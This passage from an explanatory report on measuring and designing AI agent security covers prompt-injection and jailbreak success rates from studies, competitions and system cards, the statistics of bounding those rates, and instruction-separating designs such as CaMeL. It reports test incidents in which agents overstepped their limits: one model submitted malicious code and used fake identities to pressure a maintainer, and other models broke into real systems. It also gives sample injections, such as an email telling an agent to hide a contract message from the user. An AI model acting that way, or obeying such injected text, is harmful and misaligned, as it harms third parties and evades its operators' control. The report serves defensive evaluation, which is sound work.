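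CAISI also measured success rates for individual tasks. The average across five tasks was 57%, but the rates varied widely, and running a malicious program, one of the most damaging tasks, was also among the more successful. Repeated attempts raised the average further. The mail company should likewise report disclosures separately from lesser failures, such as a rude reply.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the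 defences.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text in the prompt tells the model which instructions count | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching |
| Training | Developers train the model on known attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% against three detectors, 71% against PIGuard |
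| Hidden checks | Software runs a secret second task to see whether the text has taken over the model | 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

AgentDojo's stored attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt with special symbols, much like the tags in the STRIDE-AI chatbot test. An attacker who knew about those tags could therefore probably get around them too.

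An attacker who knew nothing about the MELON defence still succeeded 76% of the time, so hiding the design prevented only about one attack in five.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure. Their attacks on the filters used the detector's confidence score as feedback, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. In selected scenarios, the human participants broke every case and an automated search broke 69%, but the human figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people. None of the 12 defences works by restricting what the agent has permission to do, so the results aren't evidence against the mail company's two rules.

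Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove that a defence is robust. At most, a tester can report that a serious attempt to break it failed.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a company could hire. Gray Swan, a security company, has run two large competitions in which participants attack AI agents, with support from AISI and several model developers.

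The first competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and had $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked 22 models across 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, a user tried to get an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and government experts ruled on difficult appeals. Participants made 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of them got an agent to break its policies, and every model failed repeatedly.

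Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. This supports the mail company's decision to put a hostile email first on its list, although the two kinds of attack did not always have the same targets.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most models violated their policies in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Because the attacks were already known to work, this result shows what a well-prepared attacker can do, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

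The second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, lasted three weeks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

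Most scenarios had two judges. The "tool judge" was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The "prompt judge" was a language model that scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack could succeed only if the reply scored above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the reply gave the user no hint of the attack or the harmful action. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge.

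The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and the link could have been due to chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
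| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Success | The agent breaks its policy | Usually, the agent does harm and hides it |
| Published success rate | 12.7% of sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Successes divided by attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The difference between the two competitions' published rates is not good evidence that agents became much safer in a year. Most of it seems to arise because one rate is per session and the other is per attempt, and a session can contain several attempts. When both are calculated per attempt, the rates are almost equal. Even that comparison means little, because the models, the tasks and the definition of success all changed.

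The Arena's threat model was permissive: attackers could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The attackers' access supports that description, but other choices lowered the attack success rates. The rates average over beginners and experts, about three quarters of the attempts were drafts that nobody submitted for judging, and the concealment rule excluded attacks that did harm openly.

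That rule would be wrong for the mail assistant, where a leaked record counts as a leak even if the reply doesn't mention it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its published rate. The mail company uses only the equivalent of the tool judge.

The study has other weaknesses. The organisers judged each attack once, and when they reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. The paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism less likely.

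The most useful result for other testers is how well attacks that beat one model work on another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a score that overstates the model's security. The mail company should ask its testers for attacks that have beaten the best models available.

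Even the lowest rate in the Arena, 0.5%, is five times the mail company's limit of 1 in 1,000. The conditions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figure is another reason for the company to put its two rules in code outside the model.

### Figures in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on the tests of a new model. Some cards now give attack success rates for prompt injection. The figures below all come from Anthropic's cards, as VentureBeat reported them for Opus 4.6 and The Decoder for the later models.

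| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
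| Mythos 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

The last rows suggest that Anthropic has made real progress in a short time. However, 129 scenarios without a successful attack don't show that the true rate is zero, and the figures apply only to the versions named. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through their card, which has a section on prompt injection in agents.

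The rows for Opus 4.6 show why figures from different developers are hard to compare. Anthropic could have truthfully published 0%, 17.8% or 78.6% for the same model. If another developer reported only 5%, a buyer couldn't tell which of these to compare it with without knowing what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker adapted, which safeguards were on and what counted as success. Developers also choose which tests to publish.

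An outside benchmark that everyone runs the same way removes some of these difficulties, so the Gray Swan rows are probably the most useful for comparing models. However, after the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to study. Training on such attacks may well make a model safer, but it could improve the model's score on similar attacks more than its resistance to new ones.

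The mail company can use system cards to choose a model, but the cards are poor evidence for its own claim because none of them covers the company's prompt, tools or two rules.

### Keeping the test contained

A security test can itself cause harm. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could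 do. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were part of the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests.

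Testers can also connect an agent to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in stored transcripts, which is another reason to keep complete logs.

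The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, advises testers to write a threat model for the test itself, limit the agent's permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain an agent.

The mail assistant is much less dangerous than an agent built for hacking, but it can send email, and during the tests it will read instructions to send records to strangers. The company therefore tests a copy that contains only invented customer records and uses a mail server that logs every message without delivering it. Before the first attack, an engineer has the copy send a message to an outside address and checks that the message doesn't arrive.

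## Working out what the test numbers show

Suppose the mail company's testers make 300 attempts to extract a customer's record from the assistant, and all fail. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate, the share of all such attempts that would succeed, could still be well above the company's limit of 1 in 1,000.

### When no attack succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds for the next, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

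upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound for 300 attempts is about 1%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out 0.5%, since a system with that rate would pass the same test 22% of the time. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 had no successes in 129 scenarios, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.3% if each scenario counts as one independent attempt.

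The company needs 2,995 attempts with no successes to support its limit of 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 2,995. If one attempt succeeds, the company needs about 4,740. Each route in the assurance case has to meet the limit by itself, so the company needs that many attempts on every route. An automated attacker can make that many attempts by email. On the third route, where an impostor telephones an employee, testers might make 30 calls, and if all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10%.

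Comparing two versions of a system takes even more attempts than bounding one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The chance is 23% with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker seldom gives up after one failure. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

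1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1% per attempt, 200 attempts give 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The number of attempts needed for an even chance is

k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an attacker needs about 139 attempts. At 8.5%, the highest, 8 are enough.

The success rate after many attempts is therefore a different quantity from the success rate after one, but researchers sometimes compare the two. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, and the rival had one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

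Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but repetition seems to account for much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness.

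### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every scenario is equally easy to break. If attempts instead succeed 20% of the time in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%.

| Scenarios broken after | Every scenario falls at 1% per attempt | 5% of scenarios fall at 20%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt each | 1% | 1% |
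| 10 attempts each | 10% | 4% |
| 200 attempts each | 87% | 5% |

Real results lie between these two patterns. In its hijacking experiment, CAISI tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The Arena's results were uneven too. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 of the scenarios at least once. They broke 13, according to Dziemian and colleagues. Participants chose which scenarios to focus on, which explains some of the difference.

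Testers therefore need to record results by scenario. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a statistical model in which each task has its own success rate. The paper reports that, with five trials per task, the model's predictions for repeated attempts stayed close to a reference based on 80 trials. This approach is less helpful for rare attacks, because five trials of a scenario where the attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts will almost always look the same as five trials of one where it never succeeds.

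Repeated attempts at one scenario also carry less information than the same number of attempts at different ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 41 scenarios, 20 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 820 attempts carry about as much information as 122 independent ones. If all 820 failed, the upper bound would be about 2.4%, compared with 0.4% from the simple formula. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence for the published figure. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes, so the company has to take a value from an earlier test or assume a cautious one.

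A report can also be unclear about what its numbers measure. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

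NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the report AI 800-3, makes a related distinction between performance on a fixed set of test questions and on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need a wider interval because another sample of questions might have been harder. NIST suggests mixed models, which separately estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a system answers the same question repeatedly.

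A security team usually cares about the wider population, since attackers won't limit themselves to the test scenarios. The Arena's published interval for agents that use tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is too narrow to describe that population. It is narrow because it pools a very large number of attempts, but a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results, and 18 scenarios are a small sample of what such agents do.

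### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge, human or automated, can miss a successful attack or report one that failed. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failures it correctly marks as failures. The rate it reports is, on average,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take a true rate of 0.5% and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995, or about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

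true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the unrounded observed rate of 1.445%, this is 0.00445 / 0.89, which recovers 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges, and estimates the sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled.

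When successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were really 99.5%, the same observed rate would mean a true rate of 1.1%, and at 98.5% the formula would give a negative number. The company would need to label about 1,500 failed attacks by hand to know the specificity to within half a percentage point. It also can't safely reuse the result for another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the judge behaves the same way on both. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each gives 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

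Having a person check every reported success is simpler. In a test of 3,000 attempts with an observed rate of 1.4%, that means reading about 43 messages. This removes false successes but doesn't find the ones the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of only about 20% for one judge of transaction agents, and argues that a reported rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without human labels. If the sensitivity is known, dividing the upper bound by it accounts for the missed successes. With no reported successes in 300 attempts, the bound is then 1.1% for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 5% for one with 20%.

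The mail company can plant paraphrased records in the test output and count how many get past both its string search and the people who read the messages.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

The same arithmetic applies to a detector that screens incoming email. Suppose it has a recall of 95%, meaning it catches 95% of attacks, and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary messages. On the mail assistant's daily traffic, it catches 19 of the 20 attacks and raises about 2,000 false alarms:

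share of alarms that are real = 19 / (19 + 2,000) ≈ 0.9%

A seller could truthfully quote a much better figure for the same product by testing it on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary emails, in which case 99% of the alarms would be real. Accuracy is no more helpful, because the detector classifies 99% of the company's mail correctly, and a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms on the company's mail to be real.

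The 95% recall would probably not last either, since attackers will resend whatever gets past the detector.

### Attacks nobody tried

A confidence interval reflects only chance variation among attempts like the ones the testers made, so a better attack can have a success rate far outside it. In the CAISI experiment, the old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the new attack 81%, and no reasonable interval around the first figure would have included the second.

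Kaur attributes this to the difference between the distribution of test inputs and the distribution of real inputs. A flaw can affect inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up almost all real use, so a clean result puts no limit on real harm unless the owner assumes some link between the two distributions. More attempts of the same kind narrow the interval but do not strengthen that assumption.

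Skilled testers who adapt their attacks reduce the problem, but their attempts are hard to count. A tester who sends a hundred emails, each adjusted after the last one failed, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning, because the emails are not independent. What matters is how likely the whole campaign was to succeed against a seriously flawed system (q₁) and against an acceptable one (q₀). A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is seriously flawed by

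(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts them only to two thirds, because the campaign would usually succeed against either kind of system. These figures are illustrative. To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a system they know is vulnerable.

The mail company can estimate how likely a team is to find a flaw by planting one in a copy of the assistant, such as an address rule that fails on an unusual form of email address, and giving the copy to several teams without telling them about it. If only half of the teams find the flaw, a clean result from one team is modest evidence that the assistant has no such flaw. The estimate is rough because the planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a real one.

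### Setting an acceptance threshold

An acceptable attack success rate depends on how much harm a success does and how many attempts the system will face. If C is the cost of one successful attack, N the number of attempts expected in a period and B the expected loss the owner will accept for that period, then

highest acceptable rate = B / (N × C)

The company expects 1,800 attempts in 90 days. If a leaked record costs it $50,000 (an invented figure) and it will accept an expected loss of $90,000, the limit is 0.1%, the same 1 in 1,000 as in its assurance case. A system exactly at that limit would have an 83% chance of leaking at least one record in that time. If the director would accept only a 10% chance of any leak, the limit would have to be about 1 in 17,000, and the company would need roughly 51,000 clean attempts to support it by testing alone.

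The limit depends as much on the number of attempts as on the harm. If attempts rose from 20 a day to 1,000, the limit would have to be 50 times stricter to keep the expected loss the same. The company's rule of cutting off access after the first confirmed disclosure helps limit the loss, provided someone notices the disclosure quickly. Money is also an incomplete measure, since the customers whose records leak had no say in the budget.

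The person who sets the threshold should have the authority to accept the loss. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes how an organisation can pass such decisions upwards by feeding its technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The company can enter the threshold and the director's name in its register before testing starts.

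The test passes if the upper bound is below the threshold. A measured rate below the threshold is not enough. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) explains that a pass-or-fail decision also needs an estimate of uncertainty, which is harder to obtain when results are clustered.

This rule often fails good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 2,995 attempts with no successes only 22% of the time. The company could reduce this problem by making about 19,400 attempts and accepting up to 12 successes, a test that a system at half the limit would pass about four times in five. In practice, engineers would fix each leak as soon as testers found it, and the count would restart for the changed system.

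Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the system seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The test results then have to shift the odds toward "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a rate of 0.1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 9,204 clean attempts, about three times as many as are needed for the 95% bound.

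### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on evaluation statistics mostly concerns benchmarks. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft and says such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft says evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims broader than the test supports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a newer draft on another subject in November, and comments on it close on 22 February.

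Government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published joint advice in July. The advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but it does not cover red teaming or how to interpret results. A company that follows all of these documents must still decide how to count adaptive attacks and how much assurance to take from a red team that finds no problems.

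### A checklist for reading a reported rate

Developers' reports often lack even the basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. A reader who is given an attack success rate can ask:

1. What counted as a success?
2. How many successes, attempts and scenarios were there? Without these numbers, nobody can calculate an interval.
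3. Is the rate per attempt, per session or per scenario, and how many tries did the attacker have?
4. How much did the rate vary between scenarios, and which successes would have done the most damage?
5. Does the interval allow for repeated attempts at the same scenario and for attacks copied from one another?
6. How often does the judge miss a success or report a false one on this particular system?
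7. What did the attackers know, how long did they work, and did they adapt their attacks to the defence?
8. Would the same testers have found a flaw that someone had planted?
9. Which version, tools and safeguards did they test, and how many legitimate requests did that version refuse?
10. For a detector, what share of its alarms would be real at the rate of attacks the owner expects?
11. Is the upper bound below a threshold that someone set before the test, given the harm and the number of attempts expected?
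12. Which kinds of attack did nobody try?

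## Evidence from the system's design, and the limits of proof

Even if 2,995 attacks failed, the mail company would learn nothing about a method its testers never thought of. Evidence from the system's design doesn't have this weakness. If the assistant's account has no permission to delete messages, no email can make it delete one, however it is worded. The company still has to show that the permission is missing, which it can do by reading the account's settings.

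### What each kind of design evidence shows

| Design feature | What it can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | The system cannot take a certain action | Another tool or account can take it |
| Isolation, such as a machine with no internet connection | An attacker who controls the agent cannot reach anything outside | Someone configures the network wrongly |
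| Deterministic filter, a fixed program that always treats the same text the same way | Nothing outside a permitted format gets through | Text in the permitted format does harm |
| Human approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | The person agrees without reading |
| Signed model file | The file has not changed since the key's owner signed it | The owner signed a model that already had a backdoor |
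| Data provenance, a record of where data came from | Each dataset has a known source | A respectable source contained poisoned text |

Grzelak and colleagues point out that engineers can test a deterministic filter separately from the model, with ordinary unit tests. They expect high assurance when the filter checks structured output, such as by confirming that text stays within a safe subset of HTML. A filter that decides whether an email is suspicious has no exact definition to test against.

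For an agent, the filter can be a gate in front of the tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate contains no language model. In the paper's implementation, a gate that crashes lets the call through, so programming errors don't block legitimate work. This would be a mistake in a security control, because an attacker who found an input that crashed the gate could get past it. The mail company's gate rejects the call if anything goes wrong.

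*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that gates can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens", and only if software can determine from the actions so far whether the next one would break the rule. A gate may be able to enforce "never send a record to a stranger", but not "every customer eventually gets an answer", because it can't make an action happen.

Signatures and provenance records are evidence about the supply chain. A developer signs a model file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the file since. This check detects a tampered download but not a backdoor planted during training. For training data, Grzelak and colleagues recommend tamper-evident records of each dataset's source and contents. The mail company rents its model and never receives a file, so it can only ask the supplier whether these checks take place.

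Huang and colleagues use signing and provenance records as part of the evidence for scoring controls. They also describe their framework as formally verified, but the proof covers only their scoring rules, not the AI systems they score. Anyone who reads "formally verified" in a sales document should ask what was proved.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed limiting prompt injection by dividing an agent's work between two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning", 2025), which also tracks where each piece of data came from.

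Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
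2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. Anyone could have written the messages in the channel, so the interpreter gives them to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns an address, which the interpreter stores as a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits its label.
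5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives it, and the quarantined model that processes it cannot call tools. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients would stop this, but it would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

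*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Separating the models fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, while protecting the data that goes into those calls depends on the policies. Neither guarantee requires a model to recognise an attack, so the adaptive attacks that broke model-level defences would not be enough to break CaMeL. But CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy.

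### Gaps in CaMeL and its successors

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one example, a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret even though it reveals something about the balance. The plan can then send an email whenever the variable is still "rich".

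CaMeL can also leak information through the loop that makes it retry after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the plan can depend on a secret, and the loop runs outside the tracked part of the software. Repeated attempts could therefore reveal the secret one bit at a time.

An attacker would have trouble exploiting the first leak, because it requires the plan to contain particular code and the planner doesn't read the attacker's text. Still, an assurance case would be wrong to cite CaMeL's tracking as complete.

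Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. They proved that it has noninterference, which means that secrets cannot affect public results and untrusted data cannot affect trusted results. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes, or exceptions that the program states explicitly. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, which covers the software that calls the model. Their agent, Randori, practises each plan on simulated data first, so its retries reveal nothing about the real data.

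A different limitation is that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "close every ticket you open". CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks all paths through a plan before any tool runs. In one test, a user told a security agent to skip the approval step and disconnect a computer from the network, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. It also caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote by hand, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose those plans to be beyond CaMeL's capabilities, so the score doesn't measure how often the difference between the systems matters.

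*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to injections that cross from one agent to another. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Policies are of little help there because a click at a given position might log in or delete a file. The planner writes branches for everything it expects to see, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can then put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement and lead the agent to a malicious website without adding a step to the plan. The researchers' extra checks did not reliably stop this.

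Tracking where data came from also can't show whether the data is true. Randori failed in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both times on the same task. The user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

### What the restrictions cost

The main objection to these designs is that they remove an agent's ability to read something unexpected and act on it, which is what makes it useful. The measurements partly support this. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori three times on each of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. They also cite results for TypeGuard, a similar system, on 21 tasks in the Slack setting.

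| System | Tasks completed without the policies | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| TypeGuard | 15 of 21 (71%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Randori with GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 36 of 48 (75%) |

With so few tasks, each percentage for CaMeL and Randori could be off by around 20 points or more, but the loss from CaMeL's policies is large. Nikolaou and colleagues found a similar problem with a smaller model. CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of 97 ordinary tasks, although no attacker was present.

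The policies' benefit is harder to see in the same data. Among CaMeL's completed runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 with them. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan never contains the step the attacker needs, so separating the models is enough to stop the attack. The argument for the policies therefore depends mostly on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

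One reply to the objection is that an agent shouldn't do some of the lost tasks unsupervised. TypeGuard's developers observe that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user to confirm. Randori instead uses "endorsement", in which the plan specifies in advance which untrusted data to accept and for what purpose. Removing endorsement reduced the share of tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus from 75% to 63%, but endorsement also made the two successful attacks possible.

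The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents. Foerster and colleagues report that their screen-operating agent retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the figure was 28%. A product with a single job loses much less, because its owner can work out in advance most of what it will need to do.

### The mail assistant without attack rates

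The mail company can't use CaMeL as is, because its assistant has no trusted user. The request and the possible attack arrive in the same email, so a planner that read the request would also read the attack. The company can instead write a fixed plan in ordinary code that looks up the sender's record, has the model draft a reply, and sends it to the address on file. The model then controls the wording of the reply, but not which record is used or who receives the reply.

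Staff might ask for a looser rule that lets the assistant reply to any address already in the thread, since customers sometimes copy in an accountant. This rule would still prevent an injection from making the assistant email an address outside the thread. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that sandboxing alone doesn't prevent this, because an agent with permission to send mail can put sensitive data in a plausible email. But an attacker can join a thread by writing to it. They could forge a customer's address as the sender, copy in their own address and ask for the customer's details. The code would look up the customer's record and send it to the attacker as well.

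With the thread rule, the company would therefore still depend on detecting forged senders. It keeps the stricter rule, which sends the reply only to the real customer.

The first two branches of the assurance case, hostile emails and text planted in customer records, then no longer depend on attack rates. The claim for both becomes "the code never sends a record to any address except the one on file for that customer". The evidence is the code, its unit tests, and the settings that stop the assistant from sending mail any other way. The attack tests are still useful because they might show that the installed software differs from the design, but the company doesn't need thousands of failed attempts to support these branches.

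Several attacks remain:

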